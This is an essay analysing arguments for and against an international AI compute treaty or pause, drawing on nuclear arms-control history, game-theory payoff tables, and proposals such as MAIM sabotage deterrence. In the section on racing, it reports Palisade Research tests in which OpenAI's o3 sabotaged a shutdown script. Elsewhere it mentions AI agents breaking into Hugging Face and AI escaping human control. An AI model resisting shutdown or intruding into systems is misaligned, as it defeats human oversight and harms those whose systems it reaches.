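Under the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union could build large early-warning radars only on their borders, facing outwards, so that the radars could not direct a nationwide missile defence. In July 1983 an American satellite spotted a Soviet one that had been under construction for several years near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. It was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory.

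The Reagan administration declared the radar a violation in 1985. Moscow replied that it was for tracking objects in space. In December 1986 a Soviet official, Vitaly Katayev, conceded in an internal note, now published by George Washington University, that the radar contradicted the treaty, but Moscow kept denying this publicly for almost three more years. In October 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). The Soviets never finished the station and had begun to dismantle it by May 1990.

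Dodge gives the credit to political change in Moscow and very little to American pressure. That seems too strong. Washington had demanded that the Soviets dismantle the radar before it would conclude a treaty on strategic weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Shevardnadze told parliament that giving up the radar would save the ABM Treaty and open the way to the new one. Reformers made the decision, but they made it partly because they wanted something that only Washington could give them. (He also expected answers about American radars in Greenland and England, which Moscow considered violations too.)

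American pressure later failed to bring Russia back into compliance with the INF Treaty. The State Department announced in 2014 that Russia was violating the treaty, after at least a year of private talks. Russia denied the charge and expanded the forbidden activity, and the United States withdrew in 2019. But by 2014 the treaty had been in place for more than 25 years and had rid both countries of the missiles it covered. The ABM Treaty also lasted nearly two decades after the discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar. So an agreement can be worth having even if one party breaks it, as long as the violation is small compared with what both have given up, or slow enough for the other side to respond.

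The nuclear record helps supporters of a compute agreement least on the timing of detection. Governments can argue for six years about an unfinished radar because nobody can use it yet, but a finished AI model can be running on thousands of machines within days. Daley warns that if inspectors find a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

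More than half a century ago, Fred Iklé, later a senior defence official under Reagan, made the broader argument that detecting a violation is not enough, because it is the response that deters cheating. Dodge wants Congress to require a president to set out the likely violations of any new treaty, and the penalty for each, before approving it. She proposes this to make arms control less harmful, but it would be equally useful to people who want a compute agreement to succeed. Plan A's switch for disabling a rival's newer chips partly meets this requirement, provided a president would be willing to use it.

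### Does China want a treaty or not?

According to Dodge and Hochberg, China has "a strong preference" for international arms control on AI. They say China expects the United States to comply while China cheats, and that it gains from slowing the leader because it trails in both models and chips. Trachtenberg, writing about nuclear and other military forces, expects Beijing to refuse any meaningful limit. McBride and Thierer seem to hold both positions. They think illiberal countries are unlikely to join an AI agreement, noting that China declined to sign even a non-binding statement on military AI, but also warn that authoritarian governments would exploit such agreements to weaken international norms.

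These claims are hard to reconcile, because China would sign a treaty if it wanted one so that it could cheat. If it refuses to sign, the United States is in no danger of complying alone.

One coherent version of the argument is that China would sign a vague agreement that nobody could check but would reject one with real inspections. Dodge and Hochberg come close to this when they write that Beijing will take part only as far as its leaders see a comparative advantage. This version gives Washington reason to avoid a weak treaty, but not to avoid proposing a strict one. If Beijing refused, the United States would keep its lead, and if Beijing accepted, cheating would be harder than it is now, when China has made no promises and admits no inspectors.

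The critics' best answer is that negotiating has drawbacks of its own. Dodge argues that during the Cold War, arms talks weakened Congress's willingness to pay for new weapons and gave presidents a reason to play down violations. Similarly, American officials might hold back AI projects or export controls to protect a negotiation that was making no progress. They could avoid this by conceding nothing until inspections had begun, but presidents who badly want a deal do not always wait.

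Dodge and Hochberg infer from China's weakness that Beijing would use a pause to catch up, while Plan A's supporters infer that Beijing might sincerely settle for a tie. A government in that position could have both motives, and would probably act on whichever one the inspections allowed.

### Can a treaty limit something with so many uses?

A missile has one main purpose, and a satellite can count missile silos. AI is different, Dodge and Hochberg argue, because the same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". What matters is computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and they say that none of these is open to inspections or ceilings. To treat AI as a class of weapon is therefore a "category error". (By their own account, Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section that makes this argument, and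 they edited it.)

Dodge and Hochberg are right about uses, since no inspector could follow everything that people do with a chatbot. But a compute agreement would mainly restrict the chips needed to train a more powerful model, whatever its purpose. They list computing time among the things that nobody can cap, but they don't explain why, and their own policy depends on controlling the hardware that supplies it. They want Washington to deny China advanced chips, cloud access, software and chipmaking tools for as long as the United States and its allies dominate the supply, which by the estimates they cite means another five to ten years.

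Critics also argue that smuggling shows how hard any treaty would be to enforce. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. But smuggling is at least as serious a problem for export controls, under which China has every reason to help the smugglers. Under an agreement, China would have promised to declare its chips and let inspectors look for undeclared ones. It might break that promise, and enforcement would then depend on detecting the violation.

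Daley places large computing clusters between missile silos and fermenters. Silos are big, fixed and easy to recognise. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, which is one reason the treaty banning biological weapons still has no standing inspectorate. A cluster of AI chips is easy to find, like a silo, but the same machines may serve scientists, paying customers and spies. An inspector checking for forbidden training might also learn commercial and military secrets.

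McBride and Thierer think that problem is fatal because states would need deep access to one another's models, data and code, and won't grant it in such a competitive field. They also doubt that countries could agree on what a "safe" or "aligned" model is, when people within a single country can't. That doubt matters less for an agreement that limits compute, since negotiators would be arguing about numbers of chips rather than values. The need for access is a serious difficulty for Plan A, which would require companies to publish most of what McBride and Thierer expect governments to guard.

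These critics also contrast AI with nuclear weapons, whose components are rare, expensive or hard to move. They accept that training advanced AI is expensive too, but say it is rapidly becoming cheaper. Matching an existing model is, but training runs at the frontier keep getting larger. Monitoring under an agreement could therefore detect the biggest projects for some time, though better algorithms would remain a problem, the same one that led MIRI to propose limits on research.

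#### Atoms for Peace

The critics' last precedent is the sharing of nuclear technology. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that countries pool nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful use under an international agency. Dodge and Hochberg note that technology and trained people from such arrangements sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. The clearest case is India, which in 1974 exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India announced the test, so detection was not the difficulty. It called the explosion peaceful and denied breaking any promise, and the supplier countries responded by tightening their export rules. Pakistan and Iran also gained training and reactors in these years, though the link to their later programmes was less direct.

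Atoms for Peace is a poor guide to a cap on compute, because it aimed to spread a technology and a cap would restrict one. It is a better argument against schemes that offer countries technology in return for good behaviour. Dodge and Hochberg have in mind one such scheme, China's proposed AI cooperation organisation, which would promote technology sharing. Plan A is partly such a scheme too, because it involves publishing research. If the Plan A deal collapsed, the United States could switch off China's newer chips but could not take back what Chinese engineers had learned.

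### Running faster instead

Dodge and Hochberg reject a treaty and conclude that the United States should develop AI "as quickly as possible" while denying it to its rivals, although they do not think the technology is safe. They describe tests in which Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, arranged for a model to be shut down partway through its tasks. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. Dodge and Hochberg write that, in layman's terms, AI is developing "a mind of its own", and that controlling its spread is therefore very important.

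But o3 is an American model. Keeping chips from China would not stop it from resisting shutdown, and faster development would leave its developers less time to work out why it resisted. Denying China chips is sensible if the main danger is a hostile government with powerful AI, but if the main danger is the AI itself, the argument against a treaty may be correct and still leave unsolved the problem the treaty was meant to solve.

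Many critics don't accept that superintelligence poses the problem Plan A is meant to solve. Mowshowitz considers this the strongest objection to the plan, because nobody should make large sacrifices to delay superintelligence if it isn't coming soon. He expects it soon, but agrees that anyone who doesn't should oppose the plan and say so. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he wasn't sure where to begin, and described an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people like himself.

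Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doesn't know whether people who fear AI or people who think the danger is exaggerated are right. He suggests that the two camps agree now on a list of alarming events, such as unemployment above 25% or a pandemic worse than any before, and seriously consider a slowdown if enough of them happen by a set date. Both camps could accept because each expects to be proved right. Mowshowitz would love to see such a bargain, but he doubts that anyone could get people to keep it. People have already ignored many of the warning signs that they once called red lines.

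## The argument that slowing down means losing the race

Dodge and Hochberg advise building AI as quickly as possible. Their argument, which many people who fear AI also accept, is that whoever leads in AI will gain a large and perhaps permanent advantage, and that the rival will not stop. A country that holds back would therefore only hand over its lead, and the world would get the dangerous technology anyway, perhaps from a less careful builder.

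This argument is strong against a slowdown by one country alone, but weaker against a mutual slowdown on agreed terms. The difference depends on how likely AI is to go catastrophically wrong and how far ahead the United States is.

### The 2023 pause debate

The open letter of March 2023 quickly provoked this argument. Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* quotes a Microsoft executive who didn't believe Chinese institutions would slow down "simply because we decided we'd like to move more slowly". Later that year, researchers, forecasters and activists who all thought AI was dangerous debated a pause and could not agree on whether it would help.

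Scott Alexander, who later helped to write Plan A, summarised the debate in *Pause For Thought*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He calls one of the problems "burning timeline in a race". If America pauses for six months and China doesn't, America ends up where it started, with China closer behind. The same happens among companies, because those that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause.

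In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose predicted that the least cautious researchers would go to work for laboratories in countries that had not paused, that illegal laboratories would secretly rent hardware there, and that those countries' governments would invest in the hope of leaping ahead. She argued that their progress would limit how long the pause could last. As that limit approached, political pressure would probably end the pause abruptly, and developers would start using all the better chips that had appeared in the meantime. AI would then improve in a jump, which would be harder to correct than gradual progress.

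Belrose worried less about America losing to China than about a pause making AI itself more dangerous, partly because alignment researchers would have only weak models to study. She also opposed a global pause because she thought enforcing one would take some degree of global tyranny. A treaty that China obeyed would therefore answer only part of her case. Alexander considers the fear of tyranny silly, because treaties usually fail by going unsigned or not working. That answers Belrose's fear, but it also gives supporters of a treaty reason to doubt that one would succeed.

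The debate also covered a compromise that Alexander calls the surgical pause. Suppose the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind. The West could pause for just under two years, spend the time on alignment and still finish first. It could do this without China's consent, but it would have to know when dangerous AI was close and how long its lead was.

### Aschenbrenner: win first, then negotiate

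In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made military power central to the argument. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicts that superintelligence would compress decades of weapons research into a few years. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a hundred-hour ground war and lost 292 people. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable its nuclear weapons. He adds that a lead of months might be enough if AI rapidly sped up its own development.

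He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He thinks a government that took AI seriously enough to be afraid of it would also see that a delay of a few months could leave it behind for good. Each side would be tempted to break the agreement and would expect the other to do so first. The arms control of the 1980s left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. Holding back from superintelligence would be more like abolishing nuclear weapons, because a single cheat could overpower everyone else.

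Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead of about two years so that it can slow down for safety at the critical moment, perhaps for six months. He thinks a two-month lead would leave no margin for this. Once an American victory was certain, he would have Washington offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in its affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI.

The approach to that victory would be very dangerous. Aschenbrenner argues for racing because a lead of months could decide everything, but if it does, China has a strong motive to disable American data centres before the United States pulls away. He acknowledges this incentive but has little answer to it. He also saw a good chance that China would make advanced chips at large scale within a few years, but two years later, Huawei still produces only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does.

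### Amodei: from "untenable" to "we should try"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts most of the race argument but now wants AI development to slow down. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he defended export controls by arguing that if the United States and China were about even, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead.

In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI or substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that if all companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and that he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop. But he thought democracies could deny China chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, until it learned to make its own, and use the extra lead to build AI more carefully. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential*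 compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and withhold them from adversaries.

By September Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet. He still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares research on those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

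Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, whatever its competitors did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. In the same essay, he asks Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

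AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that on December 6 Amodei again opposed a unilateral American pause. He put the chance of China joining a global pause at "very low" but said "we should try". He considers a slowdown without a treaty more realistic, with democracies constraining China through export controls and better security, and China limiting its own AI because of the threat to the Communist Party. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reports that he also questioned whether a pause agreement could last. Over the year, he stopped claiming that nobody can slow AI but still argued that America must not slow down alone.

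### A two-country example

A simple game theory example helps explain why people who share Amodei's fears can disagree about a treaty. Two countries each choose whether to hold back or race. The table shows one country's payoffs, and the other country faces the same choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Each country does better by racing, whether the other races or holds back, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each country would gain by breaking it even if it were certain that the other would keep its word.

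Now suppose that racing, whether by one country or both, carries a chance p of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with 0. Every payoff except the 3 for mutual restraint is then multiplied by (1 − p).

| Chance of catastrophe | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Race 3.6, hold back 3 | Race 1.8, hold back 0.9 |
| 40% | Race 2.4, hold back 3 | Race 1.2, hold back 0.6 |

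At 10%, racing is best whatever the rival does. At 40%, a country does best to hold back if its rival holds back and to race if its rival races. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, which game theorists call an assurance game. The change happens at p = 25%, where racing alone is worth as much as mutual restraint (4(1 − p) = 3).

An official who puts the risk at 5% and an activist who puts it at 50% are therefore in different games, and each may be reasoning correctly about their own. The official would want to cheat on a treaty unless its penalties outweighed the gains, while the activist would comply if confident enough that the other side was complying too. In 2023 Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, which with these payoffs still makes the race a prisoner's dilemma.

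How confident a country must be in its rival also depends on the risk, p. Above the turning point, holding back is the better bet if the chance that the rival will also hold back is at least (1 − p)/3p. A country would have to be at least 50% sure of its rival at a 40% risk, and 78% sure at a 30% risk. If the risk were only slightly above the turning point, the country would need nearly perfect verification.

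Critics of a unilateral slowdown are right that if the rival is certain to race, racing is the best response at any risk short of 100%, provided that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer added enough danger, holding back could be the better choice. For example, if the risk is 10% with one racer and 60% with two, holding back against a racing rival is worth 0.9 and racing is worth 0.8.

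These payoffs are invented, and the turning point depends on them. If racing alone is worth 10, as someone who expects the winner to dominate the world might think, the turning point rises to 70%. If it is worth only 3.3, the turning point falls to about 9%. So people who disagree about a treaty may disagree about how much winning is worth, as well as how great the danger is.

The most important risk is the one a country would take by racing after its rival had stopped. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both think that a developer with a comfortable lead can be careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk is not fixed, because it depends on how people build AI. Suppose that a close race carries a 40% risk but a lone leader could cut it to 20%. Racing alone is then worth 3.2, which is more than mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. Someone who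 greatly fears AI could therefore still prefer a long lead to a treaty. But the leader would have to use its lead for safety, and American companies might not, because they also race one another.

### Is a lead worth that much?

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he doubts the value of winning. He asks how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. He also asks why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. This second question is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, because the more powerful he expects superintelligence to be, the less safely he can assume that it will obey whoever builds it.

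*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that Amodei should ask whether China is aggressive, rather than worry about whether it is autocratic. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people would be the most likely victims of their government's AI-enabled repression. The distinction is fair, but the danger remains, because Beijing threatens Taiwan and a government's intentions might change once it had a decisive weapon.

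America could also lose by racing. Nonzero argued in 2023 that rapid AI progress might throw American society into chaos, through unemployment and widespread political misinformation, while China, slightly behind, watched and avoided the same mistakes. This is plausible, but it is mainly a reason to be careful about how people use AI, since a country could train stronger models and still restrict their use.

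### Unilateral or mutual?

Much of the public argument is about a unilateral American pause, which hardly anyone proposes. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a satirical dialogue in which a supporter suggests a bilateral agreement and an opponent repeatedly answers that China would win if America paused unilaterally. The supporter quotes real campaigners. Pause AI, the biggest AI activist group, asks primarily for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign. Yudkowsky writes that the goal is not for one country to stop and fall behind. David Krueger, who gave the keynote speech at a round of protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, and then everyone else.

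Anthropic has similarly said that a meaningful pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and each verify that the others had stopped, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. A Fudan University analysis of the proposal concludes that the United States and China would both have to take part.

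Alexander is right that most campaigners want a mutual pause, but they might not get one. China might refuse, or sign and cheat, and the campaign could then end in a unilateral pause. Alexander accepts that this is a real worry and says he would be happy to debate it. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) adds that even if inspectors reliably caught a powerful government cheating, nobody could force it to comply. Force may not be necessary, because the other side could threaten to resume the race, which neither country wants if the danger is great enough to make this an assurance game. That threat deters cheating only if the other side would discover it in time to catch up.

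Some people, including Kokotajlo, now want America to move first. AsiaOne reports that around the beginning of December, Anthropic announced it would wait 14 days before using new models to help build their successors. The race argument applies to steps like these, and its strength depends on how much of a lead there is to lose.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Estimates range from about six months to two years.

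| Date | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| 2024 | A Chinese model reached the level of GPT-4 more than a year after OpenAI released it (Aschenbrenner) |
| Late 2025 | The American advantage in compute is worth one to two years (Alexander) |
| November 2025 | The nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up if America paused (Scher and colleagues) |
| July 2026 | The American lead is about six months (Kokotajlo) |

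In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander first estimates that America has ten times as much compute as China, which he equates with a lead of one to two years, or half to one model generation. This conversion looks reasonable, since Epoch AI reports that frontier developers' training compute grows fivefold each year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about 17 months.

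The six-month estimates concern the models themselves. If both kinds of estimate are right, Chinese developers are doing better than their share of the world's chips would suggest. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports that Anthropic's explanations include smuggled chips and access to American computing power through data centres abroad. Anthropic concluded in May 2026 that democracies start from a position of strength and mainly have to avoid squandering it. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

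All these figures are rough, and a comparison of released models misses any stronger unreleased ones. Six months is probably the better guide for judging a pause, because that estimate is more recent and describes what developers can build.

If the United States had a six-month lead and China kept its usual pace, the United States could gain at most six months of extra time without falling behind, whether it stopped for six months or worked at half speed for a year. Amodei hopes that a global pause would give researchers at least an extra year or two. To gain that much time, the United States would need China to slow down too, or chip controls that made its lead much longer.

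### Room for safety rules

Most safety rules would slow AI companies far less than a pause would. Alexander looked at the main American proposals of 2025, which would require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test models for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. He guesses that the tests might cost a company $25 million, compared with at least $25 billion to train GPT-6. People who worked at AI companies told him that complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1% of training costs, and he allows another 1% for the next round of laws. Together, these costs would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, making up the difference would take four or five days.

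Chip sales make a much larger difference. Alexander cites projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if no chips were smuggled. With smuggling at its usual rate, the ratio would fall to 10, and if Washington also allowed large sales of advanced chips to China, it would fall to about 2. Anyone who opposes safety laws because of the race with China ought to oppose those sales far more strongly. Washington has since licensed the sale of many such chips, though far fewer have reached China.

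This is a good answer to people who say that any safety law would lose the race, but it is not a defence of a compute agreement. A testing rule makes a large training run slightly more expensive, while the MIRI draft would forbid it. Alexander admits that his estimate might be too low. Ten rules that each added 10% would double the cost of training, which would use up about five months of a six-month lead. Companies can also pay a higher bill more easily than they can make up for a delay. Anthropic's 14-day wait alone would cause a longer delay than all the rules Alexander priced combined.

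### Would China slow down too?

If America slowed down, China would probably slow down too, though people who make the race argument tend to assume it wouldn't. According to Alexander, most advances in one country quickly spread to the other or get stolen, and China has adopted a strategy that observers call "fast follow". China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then it accepts models a year or two behind the best and tries to put AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner than the United States does.

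Chinese companies can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Amodei wants to limit this, according to EconoTimes. Developers who learn in these ways have less to learn when the leader stops, which is partly why Kokotajlo expects American restraint to slow China as well. If Chinese progress fell to half its usual speed, a six-month lead would last a year.

But a follower can keep copying until it has absorbed everything the leader has done. The gap still closes, only more slowly, and after that Chinese engineers would have to make advances of their own. Nobody knows how quickly they would make them. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China had produced none of the key recent breakthroughs, which suggests that they would struggle. But he also expected China to make an extraordinary effort once Beijing understood what was at stake, and an American pause might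 convince Beijing that the stakes were that high.

Automated research would make China even less dependent on American work. Aschenbrenner warns that if China stole a model that could do AI research without humans, it could continue on its own. A slowdown would therefore restrain China most while AI research still needs humans. Aschenbrenner wants to save the American lead until AI is already improving itself, but by then a stolen copy might be all China needs.

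## Smaller steps and alternatives to a treaty

Some people reject both a treaty that caps compute and a race at full speed. Some of them suggest that the United States and China discuss safety without making commitments, or that the United States restrain its own companies first. Others want each country to deter the other by threatening sabotage, or to prepare to survive whatever the other builds. None of these options requires China to accept and obey a limit, so they avoid the critics' main objection. But most of them would do little to slow AI down.

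### Talking without bargaining

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI, and in September they agreed to add a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend keeping such talks modest. Experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test for and reduce a few technical risks. These risks are cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors such as defective code that could cause a disaster in critical infrastructure. The experts might discuss red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, or ways to keep a model inside a closed environment.

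The two sides would not trade concessions. Export controls and Chinese access to the strongest American models would be off the agenda. The Americans would not press China to stop releasing its models openly, because Beijing would see that as a disguised attempt to hold back its industry. MacCarthy and Schonander think even the analyst Paul Triolo's suggestion, to negotiate red lines for AI in cyber operations, is premature. Their example is a 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government had its own reasons for that policy, and neither made it conditional on what the other did.

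Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He doesn't expect American officials to take Chinese assurances on trust, but he thinks experts who talk at length can often tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. Without that contact, each government will assume that the other is ignoring safety to win.

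The critics' objections to a treaty mostly don't apply to this proposal, because China would make no promise it could break and American companies would carry on as before. The main worry is that the talks would help China. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that technical exchanges could speed up Chinese AI development, in the way that seatbelts and brakes let people drive faster. It describes subjects such as how to run a government safety institute as less risky. Sheehan, however, would probably want even an adversary to have a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

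RAND's comparison also raises a problem for both countries, because safer AI makes racing more attractive. With the payoffs in the earlier two-country example, cutting the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 20% turns an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. If the two countries were going to race anyway, the lower risk would still leave them better off, with 1.6 each instead of 1.2. They would lose only if they might otherwise have agreed to hold back, which was worth 3 each. The dialogue therefore makes sense for anyone who agrees with the critics that a treaty is out of reach.

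### Chips for safety

A more ambitious idea is a "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease its export controls and China would promise stronger safety measures. In another Carnegie commentary, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) supports talks about testing for extreme risks but wants Washington to refuse this trade. He also considers a grand bargain to calm the whole AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable".

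Singer thinks the 2024 talks in Geneva failed partly because the Chinese delegation came to get export controls lifted while the Americans came to discuss technical dangers. He is more hopeful now because Chinese researchers have begun their own tests for extreme risks. Shanghai AI Lab has published results that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found similar to his own company's. Even so, Singer wants neither side to reveal the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data from models, or specialist knowledge in fields like biology.

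Sheehan argues that the trade would fail because making AI safe is a difficult problem that keeps changing, and only a government that wants to solve it will make progress. A government that does safety work as a concession to another country will do it half-heartedly. If Chinese officials want to discuss only chips, he says, the Americans should walk away. The timing is also bad for Washington, since China could relax its safety work later and keep the chips.

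This is a convincing argument against paying for effort, which is hard to measure. It matters less for a compute agreement, in which each country would limit its own chips in return for the other doing the same. Inspectors can count the chips in a building whether or not the owner cares about safety.

### Regulating at home first

Kokotajlo later came to think that the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it, which would slow AI without waiting for Beijing. One possible rule he described to 80,000 Hours would require leading AI companies to devote 80% of their compute to serving customers, leaving 20% for research. He guesses that they use about half for research and training now. Inspectors would only need a rough idea of what each data centre was doing, and customers would pay slightly less for AI because more chips would be available to serve them.

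Kokotajlo guesses that the rule would slow AI progress by 25% to 50%. That fits his rule of thumb that ten times as much compute makes research three times as fast, which implies a slowdown of about 35% here. If China kept its usual pace, a six-month American lead would last between one and two years. It would last longer if Chinese developers slowed down too, as he expects them to.

The rule needs no Chinese signature and no inspectors in China, and Congress could repeal it if China began to pull ahead. The argument that slowing down means losing still applies, but the potential loss is smaller and Washington has time to see how China responds. Kokotajlo's domestic programme also funds verification hardware and government expertise in AI, and both would help with a later deal with China.

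The rule itself has two weaknesses. First, it limits the share of compute that goes to research, while the total keeps growing. If the total grew fivefold a year, as the compute for frontier training runs has, a company would have as much research compute as before within about seven months. Second, the rule would become harder to enforce as AI took over more of the research, because a model that answers a customer and a model that designs the next model can run on the same machines in much the same way. Inspectors would need more than a rough look to learn who was using the model and why. Kokotajlo offered the rule as a tentative idea and said he hadn't worked it out in detail.

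### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a way for rivals to restrain each other without trust. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any country that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeds.

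If the United States came close to building superintelligence, China would be in danger whether or not the Americans could control it. If they kept control, they might be able to dominate China and even neutralise its nuclear weapons. If they lost control, the AI might threaten China as well. Chinese leaders would therefore have good reason to disable the project before it was finished. American leaders could foresee this and decide not to try to build it. The same reasoning would restrain China if it were ahead.

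Sabotage could begin with covert interference in a training run and escalate to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres. The clearest trigger would be what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that today's projects are easy targets because their data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground, most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of chips for months or years.

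In its simplest form, deterrence by threat of sabotage needs no treaty, so there is no agreement for China to break. Gray's claim that arms control is impossible between enemies doesn't apply either, because deterrence is meant for enemies. But a country that relies on sabotage has to be ready to attack another nuclear power, and most objections concern when it would attack and what would happen next.

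#### When to strike

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would surely retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney find in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence stable.

| | Nuclear attack | Bid for superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A launch is unmistakable | Progress comes in small steps |
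| Warning | The victim can see missiles coming | A rival may miss a project or misjudge it |
| Attribution | The victim knows who fired | AI-run attacks may be hard to trace |
| Response | Retaliation is very likely to succeed | Sabotage may fail or only cause a delay |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their proposal relies on prevention rather than retaliation, so it doesn't matter whether anyone can trace the sabotage. They are right about tracing, but the trigger and the warning matter even more for prevention, because the saboteur has to choose when to act.

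David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, thinks fully automated research comes far too late to serve as the trigger, since superintelligence might follow before anyone could respond. Companies also approach it gradually, so no single step looks like a reason for war. For example, AI already writes much of the leading companies' code, but it would be hard to say when this became a provocation.

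Hendrycks and Khoja expect the final stretch to take months or years. They add that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where that line is. But automated research, unlike a power outage, could go on for some time before a foreign government learned of it.

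AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, describes how a government could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, conclude that it was close to superintelligence, and order an attack. Or they might count the chips correctly but miss a new algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though the company was not trying to hide its work from saboteurs. To avoid such errors, governments would have to spy on each other more closely, which would also help them steal each other's methods.

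#### Would sabotage work?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats an argument that he and two RAND colleagues made against the proposal, that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis doubts that cyberattacks would work either. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. If a saboteur spoils a training run, developers can go back to an earlier saved copy. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the two countries often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed them down.

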